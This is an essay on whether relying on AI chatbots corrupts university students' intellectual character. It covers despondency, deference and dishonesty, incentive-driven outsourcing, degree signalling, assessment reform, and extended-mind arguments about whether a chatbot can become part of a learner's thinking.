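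Students who rely on AI for answers might develop what Locke called despondency, a readiness to give up when an inquiry gets difficult. This is a narrower fault than laziness. Finding that two historians contradict each other is uncomfortable, and a chatbot can end the discomfort in seconds. If this happens often enough, a student may come to treat confusion as something to escape. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of research on AI in computing education, reports that some students said AI made them feel "lazy" about exploring alternatives. It also describes a study in which, in about a third of cases, students pasted the whole assignment into ChatGPT and did little or nothing else. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) warns that students who get finished derivations from AI may stop trying to picture the vectors. These papers describe how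 students use one tool, and the students may not have become less persistent at anything else.

Epistemic insensibility, Battaly's name for failing to want or enjoy knowledge worth having, is the fall in *U*. AI-supplied answers could cause it because the pleasures of a subject tend to come late. Like the child who plays chess for sweets, Ruth has to put in some dull hours before she can find out whether she likes history, and submitting an AI-written essay on Robert Peel lets her skip them. A student who outsources her work from her first term may never get far enough to become interested. This seems the most serious of the four, because it would affect what she chooses to read for the rest of her life. It is also the hardest to observe, and calling it active corruption requires showing that she was more interested to begin with.

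The third candidate is deference to the last answer seen, or resignation in Locke's sense. Sparrow and Flenady describe a mechanism for it, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a computer too much. People who use a system that is nearly always right come to assume that it is always right, partly because checking it is duller and often harder than doing the work. Sparrow and Flenady have teachers in mind, who would soon stop reading essays that AI had marked, but students who are supposed to check a chatbot's answers are in much the same position. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, adds that reliable answers weaken the incentive to understand anything. The problem therefore gets worse as AI becomes more reliable.

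But trusting a reliable source isn't a vice. People would be foolish not to trust doctors and railway timetables. Hila's own standard seems to allow for this, since under it, people who can't judge the grounds for a claim should judge the reliability of whoever makes it. The vice is trusting a source without asking whether it is reliable. Ruth would show it if two chatbots gave her different causes for the repeal of the Corn Laws and she used whichever she had read second, without wanting to know why they differed.

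Flenady and Sparrow (2025) argue in *Cut the bullshit* that chatbots raise a further problem about responsibility. A historian can be held responsible for defending a claim, but a chatbot isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible for anything. When universities tell students to take responsibility for AI's output, they ask beginners to vouch for claims they can't yet assess. Students normally come to feel answerable to the standards of a subject because a teacher holds them to those standards. Flenady and Sparrow think this feeling will fade if students write with and for a machine.

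Sparrow and Flenady also call chatbot output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means speech produced without concern for truth. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that a bullshitter needs an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks, and that a chatbot can still track the truth indirectly, as a compass tracks north by following the earth's magnetic field. Routledge seems to be right that a source can be useful without caring about truth, and Sparrow and Flenady accept that chatbot output can be good evidence. Their point about students holds either way, because Ruth might get excellent information from a chatbot and still never have to defend a claim to anyone who would mind if it was false.

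The last candidate, dishonesty, would grow as students who conceal what they did find it easier each time. Some evidence suggests, though, that many students don't think they have anything to conceal. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025), another review of computing education, cites a study in which 20% of students thought it acceptable to use ChatGPT for answers in exams and 41% for solutions to assignments, though many courses forbid both. These students may have learned to excuse themselves, or they may just not know the rules. Dishonesty also depends on the rules in a way the other vices don't, since Ruth's university could end it by allowing outsourcing.

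### Who does the corrupting

Safonov, like Sparrow and Flenady, mainly blames universities. Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026), in *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, put more of the blame on technology companies. They contrast today's universities with the ideal of Wilhelm von Humboldt, the nineteenth-century Prussian reformer, who wanted professors and students to pursue knowledge together, free from commercial pressure. They argue that as universities adopt chatbots, companies gain control over how people produce knowledge and what counts as knowledge, and academics and students turn from producers of knowledge into "epistemic consumers".

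They fear that this will lead to "organized immaturity", a term they take from Andreas Scherer and colleagues for the way social and technical systems reduce people's capacity to reason in public, for the common good. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1784 that immaturity is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and who blamed it on laziness and cowardice. He remarked that if he had a book to understand things for him, he would not need to trouble himself.

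Lindebaum and colleagues expect organized immaturity to take three forms. People will stop thinking for themselves and defer to AI as an authority. Research and teaching will become more predictable, as when software proposes the next paragraph of an article based on other articles. And the technology will spread from the university into the rest of life, including how people write to one another. Among their evidence is a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, because people who think less critically may also be quicker to trust a chatbot.

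Organized immaturity is broader than epistemic corruption and less precise. A capacity can shrink through disuse in someone whose motives are fine, and apart from deference it isn't clear which vices Lindebaum and colleagues have in mind. They also accept that universities rarely lived up to Humboldt's ideal, so Richardson's objection applies again. Their account is most useful on what happens to teachers. Kidd pointed out that people within an institution can limit corruption by resisting it, as a lecturer does by caring whether Ruth has read anything. Once lecturers are outsourcing too, as in Safonov's story, there may be nobody left to resist.

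Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026), in *The dark side of technomoral life*, think people have been slow to notice such harms because AI ethics relies on too few ideas. Writers on the subject mostly discuss autonomy, justice and fairness, and when they discuss character, they focus on virtue and flourishing. Forstenzer and colleagues call this focus "bright siding". They propose the idea of "technomoral vices", which draws on epistemic vice and corruption, and take their main example from academic life. In an earlier version, *A Vice Framework for AI*, Chubb, Forstenzer and Kidd (2023) warned that people who look only at the moral benefits of AI may inadvertently create "corrupting techno-social systems".

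Their complaint seems to fit many of the rules a university might make. It could give every student the same chatbot, protect their data and require them to declare what they used, and Ruth could obey every rule while losing interest in history. A list of vices would give someone a reason to look for that loss, but it wouldn't show that the loss was happening. A framework built to correct too much optimism could also make people too suspicious. Forstenzer and colleagues don't deny that technology can also edify people, but they object to writers who mention only that side.

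Safonov goes furthest towards a remedy, proposing that universities assess students' virtues instead of their outputs, with curiosity first and then honesty, perseverance and open-mindedness. But rewarding virtues has the same problem as rewarding outputs. If Ruth can earn marks for being curious, she has a reason to look curious, and a chatbot can supply a dozen curious questions about Robert Peel as easily as an essay.

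Safonov adds that teachers can assess students in this way only through direct personal contact, which he thinks is impossible in mass online courses. This condition may matter more than the marking scheme. A tutor who spent fifteen minutes asking Ruth why Peel changed his mind would soon find out whether she had read anything, without needing to give her a mark for curiosity.

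## The case that students are responding sensibly to bad incentives

If fifteen minutes with a tutor would show whether Ruth had read anything, her university could have scheduled that meeting. Instead, it marked 2,000 words that she produced unsupervised. Some writers think only the university should be criticised for this. In their view, Ruth has worked out what it rewards and supplies that with the least effort, and anyone who calls this a vice is blaming her for an assessment that other people designed badly.

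The defence works best for tasks that teach nothing. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a study by a British organisation that covers higher education, mentions creative technology students who were assigned a twelve-page business report with costings and customer personas. Those who saw no connection with their subject relied almost entirely on AI. If they were right about the report, they saved their time for something better. Battaly's account allows for this, since nobody is insensible for ignoring knowledge that isn't worth having. But students can misjudge what is worth knowing. For example, a designer who goes freelance will need to know how to cost a job.

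Most assessed work has more purpose than that, and for this work the defence relies on a claim about measurement. A test is valid if its results support the conclusions people draw from them. A mark of 65 is supposed to support conclusions about Ruth, but after the University of Reading's markers missed 94% of the answers GPT-4 wrote, it is hard to see how a mark for an unobserved essay can do so. Bertram Gallant, Davis and Khan (2026), in *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI*, expect people to dispute all unsupervised assessment, in every discipline. A student is right not to take such a mark seriously as a measure of learning.

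People often object that tolerating AI cheating defeats the purpose of a university, which is to produce knowledgeable people. The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) replies that universities don't act as if this were their purpose, and points to grade inflation, falling entry standards and the replacement of in-person exams by online tasks. If their real aim is to give degrees to as many people as possible, it may not matter how students get them. Stock isn't defending cheats, and she ends by urging people to speak up for the intrinsic value of erudition. But if she is right, a student who wants only the certificate may have picked up that aim from the people who run the course.

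### What a degree tells an employer

Whether a student loses anything by outsourcing work depends partly on why employers pay graduates more. According to human capital theory, education gives people skills and a degree is evidence of them. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that employers could sensibly pay more for a degree that taught nothing, as long as it was easier to get for people who would be good at the job anyway, because the degree would then signal their ability.

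In Spence's example, one kind of worker produces 1 for an employer and another produces 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive kind 1, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive kind 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't enrol, because they would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, but the others do, because they spend only 0.75. Employers then find that graduates are more productive, although education hasn't made anyone more productive.

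Now suppose a chatbot lowers the cost of the same degree to 0.2 for everybody, and the two kinds of worker are equally common. Everyone enrols, so employers can no longer use the degree to tell the two kinds apart, and they pay each graduate the average, 1.5.

| Pay minus the cost of the degree | Before the chatbot | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive workers | 1 | 1.3 |
| More productive workers | 1.25 | 1.3 |

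Even the more productive workers are slightly better off, because they no longer spend 0.75 proving their ability, though they would be worse off if they made up less than 45% of the workforce. So if a degree is purely a signal, most of the work behind it was wasted, and a student who outsources that work has recognized this.

Signalling can make it prudent for a student to outsource her work, but she is still taking advantage of others. While other students do their own work and employers still pay graduates 2, a less productive student with a chatbot gets 1.8 after costs and produces 1. Her employer loses, and honest graduates may lose too as employers catch on.

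Human capital theory makes outsourcing look foolish as well. The student pays for three years of training and skips it, and she can expect higher pay only until her employer finds out. This could well happen to Ruth, because people who hire history graduates presumably want someone who can read conflicting documents and write a clear account of them, which her essay would have made her practise. Stock points out, though, that such skills matter less to employers as AI takes over demanding careers.

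In *The Case Against Education* (2018), Bryan Caplan attributed about 80% of graduates' extra pay to signalling, partly because pay jumps when people finish a degree and rises much less for each earlier year. Many labour economists think the share is far smaller. Whatever the share, employers who stop trusting degrees can test applicants themselves. An MIT committee on AI in teaching notes that many employers already care less about grades than about how applicants handle difficult interview questions and exercises (MIT, 2026). Ruth's first observed assessment might then be a job interview, when it would be too late to do the reading.

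### Whether universities should restrict AI

A university might have a duty to stop students from using AI even if they are reasoning well, but the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, finds the moral arguments for banning or heavily restricting its use weak. Critics cite the energy and water that AI uses, the risks to students' privacy and learning, and the low pay of workers who moderate content for AI companies, some of whom earn as little as $1.50 an hour.

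Some of these arguments depend on a ban making a difference. De Fine Licht replies that companies train general-purpose models whether or not one university's students use them, so a ban would prevent almost nothing. He considers an objection based on Derek Parfit's example of torturers who each add imperceptibly to a victim's pain but together do something terrible. De Fine Licht answers that one university's contribution to climate change is still too small to matter in practice. This seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, because Parfit's example was meant to show that a contribution can be wrong however small it is.

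Other arguments hold that a university shouldn't take part in a harmful practice even if its withdrawal would change nothing. De Fine Licht has a better reply to these, arguing that the harms come from how particular companies behave and that universities could press them to behave better. The principle would also rule out far too much, since no university could function without computers and servers, which contain materials mined in terrible conditions. A critic might answer that universities managed without chatbots until 2022, so banning them would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up computers.

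De Fine Licht argues that students who face a ban will use AI secretly and miss out on guidance, especially if they are short of money, time or preparation. His evidence for secret use comes from industry rather than universities. He recommends supervised tests for universities that want their students to be able to write a coherent text.

This supports the incentive defence on policy, because it gives universities a reason to change their assessments before they ban chatbots, but it doesn't clear students of blame. De Fine Licht sets aside the question of whether students act wrongly, including an argument by Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro that having ChatGPT write one's papers is morally objectionable. His comparison with computers doesn't help on this point either, since a student who outsources an essay loses the practice of writing it, however the chatbot was made.

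### How assessment shapes what students do with AI

The best evidence for the defence is that students use AI differently when they expect someone to check what they know. *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026) describes two students from one of Wonkhe's focus groups. A maths student with an exam at the end of her module said she needed to do her own assignments instead of relying on AI. A computing student whose module had only coursework had used AI on "autopilot" and done badly. Dickinson and Marshall call the computing student's use of AI a strategic response to a system that had removed the only test of her understanding.

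Other students said much the same. When one biomedical science student expects an exam, she gets AI to explain the material, argues with it and has it quiz her, but for coursework she just wants help to finish. These comparisons are suggestive, though two students on different courses differ in much more than their exams. The biomedical student's account is better evidence because it compares the same person under both kinds of assessment, but it is self-reported.

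For the larger study, Wonkhe surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions, recruiting them through students' unions that subscribe to its services and weighting the answers by gender and level of study. The focus groups, held in February and March 2026, consisted of student representatives. Only 21% of those surveyed felt that their course primarily rewarded thinking and reasoning, and a third agreed that they could get good grades without deeply understanding the material. Nearly half worried that their grades didn't fully reflect what they knew. 38% said they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources, though the same is probably true of many professors.

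Students who believed their course mainly rewarded outputs used AI at about twice the rate of those who felt it valued thinking. Wonkhe concludes that assessment design is the factor most strongly associated with whether AI supports learning or replaces it. But the survey measured students' opinions of their courses, not the courses themselves. Students who already rely on AI have a reason to decide that their course is only about outputs, and unhappy students may give gloomy answers to every question. Student representatives and people who answer union surveys may also be more engaged than most students.

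Time also matters. In an appendix, Wonkhe (2026) reports that 40% of AI users who qualified for a bursary called time pressure and deadlines a major factor in how they used it, compared with 17% of those who did not. This fits the defence, since a student who works evenings to pay her rent gives up more for every hour in the library than one who doesn't need the job.

When students said what they consider in deciding how to use AI, ethics and the value of the learning came far ahead of the risk of detection, which fits this argument less well. People flatter themselves in surveys, but if these answers are even partly true, students are not just calculating what they can get away with.

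Guidance from teachers may also make a difference. McQuiston (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn*, reports a University of Southern California survey of 1,000 American college students. Most used AI for "executive help", meaning quick answers with little effort, rather than "instrumental help", such as having a concept explained so that they could work alone. Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it to learn. These students may have chosen more attentive professors or already been keener to learn. But if the encouragement itself helped, the professors influenced how students used AI without changing any marks.

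The MIT committee, which reported in August 2026, warns of "cognitive surrender", in which students hardly deliberate and fall back on AI at the first hint of struggle. The term comes from a preprint that *The evidence underneath* attributes to Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, who gave reasoning problems to nearly 1,400 people. The committee reports only "early signals" that reliance on chatbots weakens memory and critical thinking. Students told it that the temptation was greatest when they feared missing a deadline, so incentives play a part too. But in a survey by MIT's student newspaper in autumn 2025, 67% of undergraduates were very concerned about overreliance on AI. A student who gives in at the first difficulty and wishes she hadn't is closer to being weak-willed than to reasoning soundly about a bad system.

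The committee still treats grades as part of the problem. It discussed, as a thought experiment, whether many of the incentives to cheat with AI would disappear if MIT had no grades. It also opposed capping the number of top grades, because competing for them would tempt students even more to cut corners.

### Observed exams and open tasks

If the fault lies in what universities reward, they should reward something a chatbot can't supply. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment* distinguishes "discursive" changes, which tell students what they may use AI for, from "structural" changes to the assessment itself. The incentive defence favours structural change, since a rule that nobody can enforce doesn't change the incentives.

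The University of Sydney has one of the most developed schemes. In *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, it divides all assessment into two lanes:

- **Secure tasks** take place in person and under supervision, as exams, tests, practicals, placements or live conversations. The examiner decides whether students may use AI.
- **Open tasks**, such as essays, portfolios and research projects, are there to help students learn. Teachers cannot ban or restrict AI in them.

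An open task and a secure one can be based on the same piece of work. A student might prepare a presentation with AI, then answer questions about it live. Ruth could write an essay on the Corn Laws however she liked, then have a conversation about Peel that she couldn't delegate.

Sydney wants secure tasks at milestones across a whole degree rather than in every unit, because supervision is expensive and intrusive. In 2024 its students made over 2.2 million submissions and sat about 287,000 formal exams and in-semester tests, or roughly one for every eight submissions. The university planned to move to the new categories from the second semester of 2025. The framework reports no results, so it is unclear whether the scheme has improved learning.

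Other Australian institutions have made similar changes. Curtin University switched off its AI detector from 1 January 2026 and advises teachers against banning AI in unsupervised work. Under the NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026), schools in New South Wales may set only one take-home task for the state's final school certificate, and it can count for at most 15% of the school-based marks.

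The early complaints are about inconvenience and fairness. According to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, some courses at the University of Queensland held oral exams in the evening or at weekends, which annoyed students. A teacher at the Australian National University feared that the reforms proposed there would set back students who are disabled or care for relatives. *The off-ramp* makes a similar objection to the two-lane approach. Wonkhe's students were divided. They wanted chances to show what they understood, but a mature student said that an interview-style assessment had distressed many people on the course, and that she expressed herself better on paper.

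Supervised exams may not stay secure. *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks banning smart glasses won't solve the problem. In *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (Times Higher Education, 2026), a provost calls in-person exams a poor test of students' skills.

The MIT committee warns that if exams count for more, students have less reason to work hard on the long problem sets and projects through which they master a subject. It recommends oral exams, portfolios, and take-home work paired with a conversation in class. Sydney's open tasks raise the same worry. If students earn marks for an open essay and nobody asks them about it afterwards, they are rewarded for output much as before, and the rules now let them outsource the work.

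### A sensible habit is still a habit

A critic who talks of corruption can accept nearly all of this. Kidd's definition already puts the cause in the educational system, and saying that Ruth has acquired a vice doesn't settle whether she is to blame for it. The critic adds that the system changes Ruth as well as what she hands in. What people do repeatedly shapes their characters, even when they have good reasons for doing it, as the baseball players who kept quiet about steroids had.

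A postgraduate in one of Wonkhe's focus groups described a friend, an international student, who worked hard, avoided AI and got a lower second. The friend felt forced to start using it and now gets good grades, but isn't sure whether they have learned anything. Wonkhe says the assessment system "trained" the student to stop learning, which is very close to what a corruption theorist would say. But the story is second-hand, and a student who still notices the loss isn't wholly indifferent to it.

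The MIT committee fears that students will see assignments as outputs and knowledge as something to acquire as efficiently as possible, and take this attitude into their working lives. Bertram Gallant and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jean Guerrero-Dib and colleagues, who argue that habitual dishonesty at university can make dishonesty at work seem normal. Some people who are dishonest at both may have been dishonest before they enrolled.

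A finance student in Wonkhe's study uses AI as much as possible on modules he dislikes and only for brainstorming on modules he cares about. He seems to decide module by module, which is hard to explain as general laziness. Matthews would reply that vices often start with particular things, so the student could be growing lazy about some subjects and not others. The student may also dislike some of those modules because he has never worked at them.

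The critic can also question the word "sensible". Outsourcing may be the best way for Ruth to get what she wants this term, but if several years of it would leave her caring about much less, a decision that ignores that loss is not very sensible. The defender's best answer is probably that a nineteen-year-old with rent to pay can't be expected to foresee this, but her university can.

Both sides would therefore welcome a conversation about Peel, but they expect different results. If Ruth has only been responding to incentives, she should start reading properly once she knows the conversation is coming. If she has changed, she may read just enough to get through it. One doctoral student in Wonkhe's study found before a presentation that she couldn't remember her own topic, because she had relied on ChatGPT instead of learning it. She prepared the next one without AI and felt much more confident.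 She recovered quickly, but Ruth may not be as bothered by not knowing her subject.

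## The case that AI can extend the learner's mind

The doctoral student who couldn't remember her own topic presumably had ChatGPT's notes on it somewhere on her laptop. Most people would say she didn't know the topic, because the notes weren't in her head, but some philosophers doubt that the mind is confined to the head. If a tool can be part of how someone thinks, a student who always works with a chatbot may be no worse a thinker than one who always works with pen and paper.

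### Otto's notebook

Tetris players have to work out whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in the mind takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, take these figures from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking, and that the button differs from it only in being outside her skull. They conclude that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking, a view philosophers call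 extended cognition.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs too can lie outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. They say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. The notebook only has to be reliably there when he needs it. He might lose it, but people also lose the use of their brains when they are asleep or drunk.

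Someone could make this argument for Ruth, since her phone is at least as reliable as Otto's notebook. But the notebook holds what Otto has learned and written down, whereas the chatbot can give Ruth an essay on a question she has never thought about. Clark and Chalmers's test doesn't obviously exclude the essay, because a chip in her brain that wrote essays would be inside her head. We could still ask whether she deserved any credit for the essays, a question Duncan Pritchard has tried to answer for education.

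### When a tool becomes part of the thinker

Kidd found Pritchard's worry about gadgets in schools too vague, but Pritchard also proposed an answer to it. In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard begins with the example of British money. Until 1971 a pound was 20 shillings and a shilling was 12 pence, so schools trained children to do the awkward mental arithmetic that shopping required. Decimal coins, electronic tills and calculators have since removed most of the need for it. Pritchard says that people who think schools have therefore "dumbed down" are assuming that a child's abilities can't extend beyond her body.

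Teachers often call the help they give "scaffolding" because they take it away once the pupil can manage alone. Pritchard points out that builders also use scaffolding to put up bridges, which join two things permanently. A teacher might show a child what adding and multiplying are, then train her to do hard sums on a calculator, which she keeps using after the teacher's help ends. What matters for Pritchard is that when she gets a hard sum right, the success is still largely to her credit. If schools want to develop unaided abilities, pupils should sit exams without technology, but if schools want pupils to think well with tools, an exam that allows tools may be a better test.

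Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, explains what it takes for a tool to become part of someone's cognitive character, meaning her abilities and traits as a thinker:

- She uses it as fluently as she uses her own faculties.
- Information flows both ways. What she sees may stir a memory, for example, and the memory may change where she looks next.
- Conflicts have consequences. If her eyes and her memory disagree, she looks again, discounts one of them or waits for more evidence.

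The learner doesn't have to explain why she trusts the tool, just as most people can't explain why they trust their eyes.

These conditions exclude the essay that Ruth got in a minute. Nothing she knew about the 1840s affected it, and she might not have noticed if it had contradicted her lecturer. She could meet the conditions if she instead spent the week questioning a chatbot about Peel, checking its answers against a book and asking better questions as she went. Pritchard's view therefore supports heavy use of AI, but not outsourcing.

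He also argues that intellectual virtues such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness cannot be extended. He imagines a device that challenges its owner whenever she jumps to a conclusion. She may come to rely on it so smoothly that checking her judgements becomes an extended ability, but if she doesn't care about the truth, the checking is only a habit. If she does care, and has decided that the device helps her find the truth, she is using it as an instrument, and the virtue is hers alone.

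The second half of this argument seems doubtful. People choose their glasses deliberately and soon forget that they are wearing them, so a reasoned decision to use a tool doesn't stop its use from becoming seamless. Pritchard's conclusion still holds, because a device can prompt someone to check her beliefs without making her want to know whether they are true.

Pritchard's last example in *Neuromedia and the epistemology of education* is a child with wearable technology, or a version of it inside her body, who could know far more facts than any child before her. He is willing to call this knowledge, but he thinks her schooling would be seriously deficient if she only received facts and never questioned them or looked for more. He takes such technology to remind us that the main epistemic aim of education isn't a body of knowledge.

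### Can anyone tell when a chatbot qualifies?

Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology‑Education Tension*, accepts that chatbots might sometimes extend a student's thinking but doubts that a teacher could tell when. Philosophers who believe in extended cognition disagree about what it requires. Observation can't settle whether it occurs, because a rival theory, on which tools only influence thinking that happens inside the body, makes the same predictions. Cases of extension may also be rare, as Pritchard (2015) acknowledged in *Intellectual virtue, extended cognition, and the epistemology of education*. According to Cassinadri, Pritchard held in that chapter that extension takes a good deal of intellectual virtue. By 2018 he thought it could happen without any reflection, so his earlier and later views could lead to different conclusions about a fluent but incurious user.

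Cassinadri's most important objection is that a tool can extend one part of a person's cognitive character and stunt another. A chatbot might become part of how Ruth finds sources and leave her less inclined to question them. Her tutor could know that she and the chatbot formed a single thinking system and still not know whether the arrangement was good for her.

He therefore looks at what the tool contributes to a particular task, adapting a classification by Marco Fasoli:

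| Role of the tool | A driver with satnav | Ruth with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary: she does most of the work and could do it all | Glances at it to confirm a turning | Asks for objections to an argument she has drafted |
| Substitutive: it does most of the work, though she could do it | Follows it through a town she knows | Has it write an essay she could have written |
| Constitutive: she can't do the task without it | Would be lost if it failed | Can no longer write an essay alone |

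Cassinadri suggests that people may go from consulting a tool to obeying it, and then to needing it. He cites two studies in which some airline pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes flew poorly by hand. Losing that skill matters because autopilots can fail, but losing other skills may be worth accepting. He would let a teacher ban calculators for young children but allow them in a physics exam, where knowing when to use one is a sign of good judgement.

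This is sensible, but it leaves teachers to decide whether writing an essay is more like long division or landing a plane. Cassinadri argues that virtues matter more than abilities, so a teacher can let a chatbot do some of the work if students still have to judge the result. They might rank several of its answers and defend the ranking, or find its mistakes. He was writing about GPT-3.5, which made many mistakes, but he foresaw that later systems might not and proposed that students could then compare flawless answers with flawed ones.

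### What happened with calculators

People who aren't worried about chatbots often point out that schools survived the calculator. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made the same comparison. *The calculator analogy* (December 2025), by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, revisits the evidence.

In the 1970s some teachers feared that children wouldn't be able to count if their calculator batteries went dead. Four meta-analyses published between 1986 and 2010, one of them covering computers more broadly, found little to support this. Effects on calculation, understanding and problem-solving were small to moderate and mostly positive. Pupils gained more from lessons designed around the calculator than from using it for drills or to check answers. Those who learned with calculators but took tests without them gained very little, though they lost nothing. Pupils who used calculators were also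 more confident and enjoyed maths more. Their greater enjoyment is relevant to corruption because it suggests that handing over the tedious part of a subject needn't make people care less about the rest.

However, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reported in their 1986 analysis that sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average fourth graders, aged nine or ten. One finding about one age group could be chance, but it fits Pritchard's picture, in which the child learns what multiplication is before she gets a calculator.

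Voinea and colleagues still think the comparison fails. They divide a task into three stages: framing the problem, transforming the inputs into a result, and interpreting that result. A calculator does only the second.

| Stage | Splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator | Answering an essay question with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The diner decides which numbers count and that she should divide | The chatbot can decide which causes of the repeal to discuss |
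| Transforming | The calculator adds and divides | The chatbot can build the argument |
| Interpreting | The diner judges whether the answer makes sense | The chatbot can write the conclusion and say why it matters |

They mention two further differences. A calculator shows a number that someone has to interpret, while a chatbot's prose looks finished. A calculator is also right if the user enters the right sum, while a chatbot can answer a good question wrongly, so its user has more to check. This last difference should shrink as chatbots become more accurate. The difference in scope won't, and it matters most here because a history student would practise curiosity and judgement by framing and interpreting.

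A chatbot doesn't have to do all three stages. Ruth could frame the question herself and use the chatbot only to find speeches from 1846. Voinea and colleagues reply that a tool's affordances include what it draws people to do as well as what it lets them do. Someone who writes with a spellchecker for years may stop thinking about spelling because she expects it to catch her mistakes. The temptation to rely on a chatbot is stronger because it will take over the whole task at any point.

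Research by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand complex systems much better than they do. One reason is that someone who solves a problem with a device may credit her own understanding for what the device supplied. This complicates the view that a chatbot can extend a student's mind. A student who feels that the chatbot's ideas have become her own could be describing real integration or making this mistake, and she may be unable to tell which. Asking her to explain the ideas without the chatbot would help to settle it, so occasional unaided tests are useful even to someone who believes in extended minds.

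### Flamingos on Lake Constance

A chatbot can also answer questions, so it might extend a learner's mind by teaching her. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, asks whether it could help someone understand a subject, which she takes to depend on how well a person's beliefs fit together. Malfatti thinks a good teacher needs epistemic empathy, the ability to see how a student views things and where that view goes wrong. The teacher also needs epistemic care, which means acting for the student's good as a thinker, sometimes against the student's wishes. Unlike Cooper, Malfatti doesn't think a teacher has to be sincere. In her view, a creationist can teach evolution well if she sticks to the evidence because she thinks that is her duty.

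Malfatti imagines a pupil who sees flamingos on Lake Constance, in central Europe, and supposes they escaped from a zoo. The teacher says there is no zoo nearby and connects the birds with the warm November day, the changing climate and the green parrots the class saw at school the week before. When Malfatti told ChatGPT about the flamingos, it offered three possible explanations (migration, escape and deliberate release) and suggested asking local wildlife authorities. She was impressed that it offered explanations when she had only called the birds weird. When she told it that the Earth is flat, it encouraged her to examine the evidence and talk to experts. When she asked for help convincing her friends, it listed some flat-Earth arguments, with warnings before and after.

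These were a few exchanges with one version of one chatbot, and Malfatti judged the replies herself. Trials of AI tutors are better evidence of what students learn. The flamingo reply also lacked the best feature of the imagined teacher's answer, its connection with things the pupil had already seen. Malfatti expects a chatbot with enough information about its user could make such connections.

The flat-Earth exchange is more discouraging for Ruth, because ChatGPT supplied the arguments anyway. Malfatti's example of care is a teacher whose student memorises isolated facts to win quiz nights. The teacher could persuade him to want more, or set an exam he can't pass without understanding. A chatbot might manage the first, but it doesn't set the exam, and a student who asks it for an essay on the Corn Laws will usually get one. Malfatti concludes that ChatGPT might become able to take care of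 its users as thinkers but will never care about them.

### Everyone depends on something

Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, find a kind of "intellectual survivalism" behind the objection that someone who can't think without a chatbot is worse off than someone who can, whatever philosophers say about where her mind ends. Most people can't grow their own food or build their own houses, and schools rightly don't train them to survive the collapse of society. People have also lost many abilities without much harm. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and he may have been right, since Greek poets passed on the 12,109 lines of the *Odyssey* for generations without writing, but few people now would give up books to get that ability back.

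Whether a person knows something can depend on factors outside her own agency as a thinker, even if her abilities are excellent. Pritchard calls this epistemic dependence. If the man Mary saw in the chair had been her husband, she would have known that he was in the room without looking any more carefully. Ruth's week in the library would likewise have depended on archivists, editors and other historians. So needing help can't in itself be a vice.

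Aylsworth and Castro still think that students should write their own humanities papers. They hold, following Immanuel Kant, that everyone has a duty to respect and develop her capacity to choose and pursue her own ends. Writing a paper that weighs reasons for and against a conclusion exercises that capacity, unlike changing a typewriter ribbon. A spellchecker is fine because the ideas remain the student's.

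This seems a better guide than a general fear of dependence, and it explains why judgement about ends is a bad thing to hand over to AI. Someone who can no longer ask what is worth wanting can't judge whether she should have kept that ability. The argument applies less clearly to an essay on the Corn Laws than to one on justice or free will, although judging why Peel changed his mind about the laws also requires some thought about what he had reason to want.

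### Where the virtues would come from

Defenders of the extended mind concede a good deal to its critics. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a conference talk from April 2026, predicts that AI will become a seamless part of how students think. It argues that this makes the problem worse, because students will find AI as natural to use as their own memory and will have less reason to develop abilities of their own. Rivera‑Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, also start from extended cognition and see a risk that AI will do students' thinking for them and leave them passive.

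To resist, according to Voinea and colleagues, a student needs patience with not knowing, a habit of rethinking first answers, suspicion of claims that merely sound good, and enough humility to treat the chatbot as a fallible partner rather than an authority. She needs these traits to use a chatbot well, but she is at university partly to acquire them. Aristotle answered a similar circular problem by saying that beginners practise good actions before they have the virtue, usually with a guide.

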